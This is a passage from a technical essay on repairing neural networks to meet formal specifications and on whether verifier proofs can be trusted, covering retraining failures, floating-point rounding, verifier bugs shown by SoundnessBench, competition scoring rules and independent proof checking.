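Retraining may have failed too, for a different reason in each loop. Ouroboros refits the line to its enlarged training data by least squares, which minimises the average squared error, not the largest error. Suppose a model must output the same number c for every input. Nine training examples have the correct answer 0, one has the correct answer 10, and no error may exceed 5. Setting c = 5 meets this requirement, but least squares gives the average, 1, which is wrong by 9 on the last example. If each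 round adds another copy of that example, the average after five rounds is 4, and the error is still 6. The average would reach 5 after eight rounds and the loop would succeed, but a loop limited to five rounds would report a failure. A better verifier would not help, because there is only one counterexample to find.

SpecRepair's penalty method would reach c = 5 in this example once the penalty weight had grown to 8, if gradient descent had time to converge. On the index lines, gradient descent ran for 150 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻¹³. A rate this small makes sense if the keys enter the model as numbers up to a million. In one step, an error of 100 positions at the largest key then changes the slope enough to move the prediction there by 20 positions, but it changes the intercept by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Gradient descent would in effect adjust only the slope, although the repair may also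 need to change the intercept.

Boetius and colleagues attribute the failed repairs in their experiments to timeouts or to retraining that could not remove all counterexamples. They saw no sign of endless runs, but none could have occurred in runs limited to two or five rounds. They also had to rewrite Ouroboros because the original code was not public. They checked their version by comparing the average size of their specifications with the published figure, which supports their construction of the indexes but does not test the repair loop.

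Rerunning the 100 lines without round limits, changing one component at a time, would settle the question. If quadratic programming replaced gradient descent but used only the stored counterexamples, the number of additional successes would show how many failures came from retraining. Replacing ERAN with a check of both ends of each range would isolate the effect of the verifier's choice of counterexamples.

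### Why failures of deep networks are harder to diagnose

No practical method does for deep networks what quadratic programming does for lines. A deep network's output depends on products of weights from different layers, so the constraints are no longer linear in the weights, and the location of the worst input is not fixed. A failed run of gradient descent does not show that the specification is impossible to satisfy. According to Boetius and colleagues, a method based on "decoupled" networks guarantees termination and an optimal repair, but only for two-dimensional inputs.

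It is unclear what it should mean for a repair to be "impossible". The ACAS Xu property φ2 can always be repaired by setting all weights in the last layer to 0 and giving "clear of conflict" the score 0 and every other advisory the score 1. Then f is 1 everywhere and the proof is trivial. But because the system picks the advisory with the lowest score, it would announce "clear of conflict" in every encounter, including those that end in a collision. A useful test must check whether some network both meets the specification and keeps a stated level of accuracy. Failing to find such a network does not prove that none exists.

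A successful repair is more informative because it shows that every other method's failure on the same network was avoidable. The loop with an early-exit verifier repaired six ACAS Xu networks on which the loop with an optimal verifier timed out, so verification time was the obstacle there. For the networks that assign keys to blocks, the number of successful repairs ranged from 45 to 47 out of 50, depending on the source of the counterexamples. At least two failures were therefore avoidable, and Boetius and colleagues attribute them to retraining, which could remove one set of counterexamples but not another.

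Researchers could get firmer evidence on why repairs fail by taking an accurate deep network that has been proved to meet its specification and training it further until it violates that specification. The old weights would be a known repair, so any failure to repair the damaged network would happen even though a repair exists. Recording whether each run ended in a timeout, in failed retraining or at a round limit would then show what caused each failure. Faults introduced on purpose may be easier or harder to remove than natural ones, so researchers would still need to compare the results with ordinary repairs.

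### Exact proofs and rounded outputs

A successful repair raises the other disputed point, which is whether its proof can be trusted. Many verifiers reason about a network of real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds each result. For x between 1 and 2, consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − ReLU(100,000,000) − 0.5,

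which must satisfy y ≥ 0. In real arithmetic, y is x − 0.5, so it is at least 0.5 and the proof is easy. But 32-bit numbers of this size are 8 apart, so x + 100,000,000 rounds back to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, y is −0.5 for every x. If it first subtracts 0.5 from one of them, the 0.5 disappears in rounding as well, and y is 0. The same weights violate the requirement in one order of calculation and satisfy it in another. With 64-bit numbers, y would be almost exactly x − 0.5, so testing the network in that format would not reveal the problem.

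Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually far smaller. These errors matter most when f is close to 0, where retraining without a margin tends to leave it.

Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier's own calculations may produce a lower bound that is slightly too high, so that the proof is wrong even for the real-number network. Or the proof may be correct for that network while the deployed version behaves differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) focuses on the second problem and argues that verifiers described as sound bound the full-precision model when they should bound the deployed one.

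In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard took a pretrained network and efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites. Because Jia and Rinard searched for errors on purpose, their work shows that such errors exist and that an attacker can exploit them, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

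Verifying the program that computes the network, including its rounding, would remove the mismatch, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. No tool correctly proved more than 76 of them safe, and one, PeSCo, reported between 10 and 27 unsafe programs as safe, depending on how it modelled the mathematical functions. Many of the other runs ended in timeouts, memory failures or errors.

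### False proofs from programming errors

Like rounding, ordinary bugs in the verifier can invalidate a proof. Verifiers are large programs, and their bugs are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant had found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

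In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case and offer a test with known answers. They trained 26 small classifiers to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and correct answers nearby. One part of the training loss rewarded the planted mistakes, but only up to a small margin, because large violations would have been easier to find. The other part trained the networks against attacks on all other inputs. They then ran much stronger attacks, with up to 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that no attack had found. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of these cases is therefore wrong.

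| Verifier | False proofs | Counterexamples tested |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all concerned networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with the same software package, auto_LiRPA. The package treated all neighbouring windows as if they had no overlaps or gaps, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when they did. Its developers have fixed the error, and both tools have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

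These results matter for repair because the planted counterexamples resemble those that remain after retraining. Zhou and colleagues measured two of the networks and found that changing each input value by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right answer. Most verifiers also failed to find most of the counterexamples within 100 seconds. If a verifier wrongly accepts a network with such a slight violation, a falsifier may well miss the violation too.

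### How the competition handles borderline cases

The annual competition changed its rules in 2026 because of disagreements about such slight violations. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem, since a property can hold exactly but fail under the looser conditions. One tool could then prove a property and another could "refute" it, and both answers would count as correct.

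Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly in the allowed set. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check the output:

- If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and overrules other tools' claims to have proved the property.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the result cannot be used against a rival's proof.
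- Any other reported counterexample counts as incorrect.

Contradictory answers can therefore still earn points, but a borderline counterexample no longer settles the dispute. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also subject to rounding. Keeping the software fixed makes that run's verdict reproducible, but not necessarily valid on every other computer.

A repair loop needs a stricter policy, because a counterexample that violates the property only within the tolerance gives retraining nothing to correct, and storing it can cause a stall. The competition's tolerance of 10⁻⁴ happens to equal the training margin that Boetius and colleagues used with SpecRepair's retraining. If its outputs are on a similar scale, a network that only just reaches this margin is still in the range that the organisers treat as too close to decide.

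The competition detects false proofs less reliably than false counterexamples. A claim of "proved" normally loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every property in a version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. After the 2026 edition, the organisers were still considering whether to score tools against known answers like these. Their count of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. The largest total, 955, belongs to Agate, a new tool whose developer reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

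### How a loop can select a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's low error rate on benchmark networks may not carry over to repair, because a repair loop keeps the first network that the verifier accepts. If the verifier wrongly accepts some unsafe networks, the loop is more likely to produce one of them as it runs more rounds.

Suppose that only 1 in 100 candidate networks is safe, and that the verifier accepts every safe candidate and 1 in 100 of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would accept 100 safe ones and 99 unsafe ones. Almost half of the accepted candidates would be unsafe, although the verifier is wrong about only 1% of all candidates. If half of the candidates were safe, it would accept 5,000 safe ones and 50 unsafe ones, so only about 1% of those accepted would be unsafe.

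Loose bounds make the problem worse. If half of 10,000 candidates are safe, and the verifier proves only 1 in 100 of the safe networks while wrongly proving 1 in 100 of the unsafe ones, it accepts 50 of each. A loop that often stalls on safe networks is therefore more likely to end with a false proof, if the rate of false proofs stays the same.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, whereas real errors follow patterns. Retraining without a margin moves f towards 0, where rounding matters most. Training directly against a verifier's bound could be riskier still, because the gradient points towards weights with a higher *computed* bound, whether the network is safer or the computation is wrong.

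SobolBox suggests how much the setting could matter. The tool samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Ladner and colleagues quote its developer's description of these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2026, it reported 115 properties as proved and received no penalty. In a repair loop, the same tool would accept the first network whose remaining violations its search missed.

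The practical importance of this argument is unknown. Zhou and colleagues planted their counterexamples, so their results do not show how often repair produces a network that a verifier wrongly accepts. Boetius and colleagues did not measure that rate either. Their runs were also not exceedingly long, so the loop had fewer candidates to choose from, which weakens the effect.

### Margins and independent checks

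People who rely on repair loops can reply that the risk is manageable. To guard against rounding errors, the loop can require the final proof to include a margin. If rounding changes f by at most η on any allowed input, a correct proof that f ≥ η for the real-number network ensures that f ≥ 0 for the deployed network. A margin used only in training does not ensure this. The value of η has to come from an analysis of the network and the order of its calculations. In the example with 100,000,000, rounding lowers y by as much as 2, so a proven margin of 0.5 is too small.

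A fixed margin does not protect against programming errors, which can make a bound wrong by any amount, but an independent check of the proof can catch many of them. For the network y = b − |x| with b = 1.5 and x between −1 and 1, a proof that y is never negative can split the inputs at 0 and derive a contradiction in each half. When x is at least 0, y + x equals 1.5, but if y were negative, y + x would be below 1, because x is at most 1. The other half works the same way with −x. A checker only has to repeat these additions. If a faulty verifier claimed to have proved the same property for b = 0.9, the sum would be 0.9, which does not contradict "below 1", and the checker would reject the proof.

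*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) applies this idea to whole networks. The verifier records its case splits as a tree, and the checker recomputes a combination of linear equations at each leaf. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If numerical error has led to a false proof, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker with exact arithmetic, written in a language that allows proofs about the checker itself. Its developers had verified only part of it at that time.

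Such proofs can be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed facts that the verifier had derived but the proof did not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. This makes checking more practical for a repair loop, which needs to check only the last proof. Still, only some verifiers produce proofs, and the competition does not yet require them.

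A checked proof covers only the equations the checker receives, so a mistake in translating the network into equations can go undetected if the verifier and the checker share the translation. Even a perfect checker would accept the example with 100,000,000, because its proof is correct in real arithmetic. The loop therefore needs both a checked proof and a large enough margin.

Running a second verifier on the final network is easier to arrange, but the two tools should not share the relevant code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs on the networks with average pooling, whereas PyRAT returned no false verdicts on them. The verifier ACT, which entered the 2026 competition, includes a test that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the computed bounds. Any value outside them reveals an error, but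 passing the test does not prove that the bounds are right.

To measure the selection effect, researchers could run many repairs and check every accepted network with an exact proof checker and a long search for violations in the deployed arithmetic. They would then compare the rate of false proofs among these networks with the rate among networks that had similar lowest values of f but that no repair loop had selected. Repeating the repairs with several margins would show how much protection each margin gives. Researchers could test the method on the old version of auto_LiRPA, which has a known error in average pooling. If the argument is right, a loop built on that version should produce false proofs. The experiment would have to be large, because if 1 in 1,000 accepted networks were unsafe, it would take about 3,000 repairs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.
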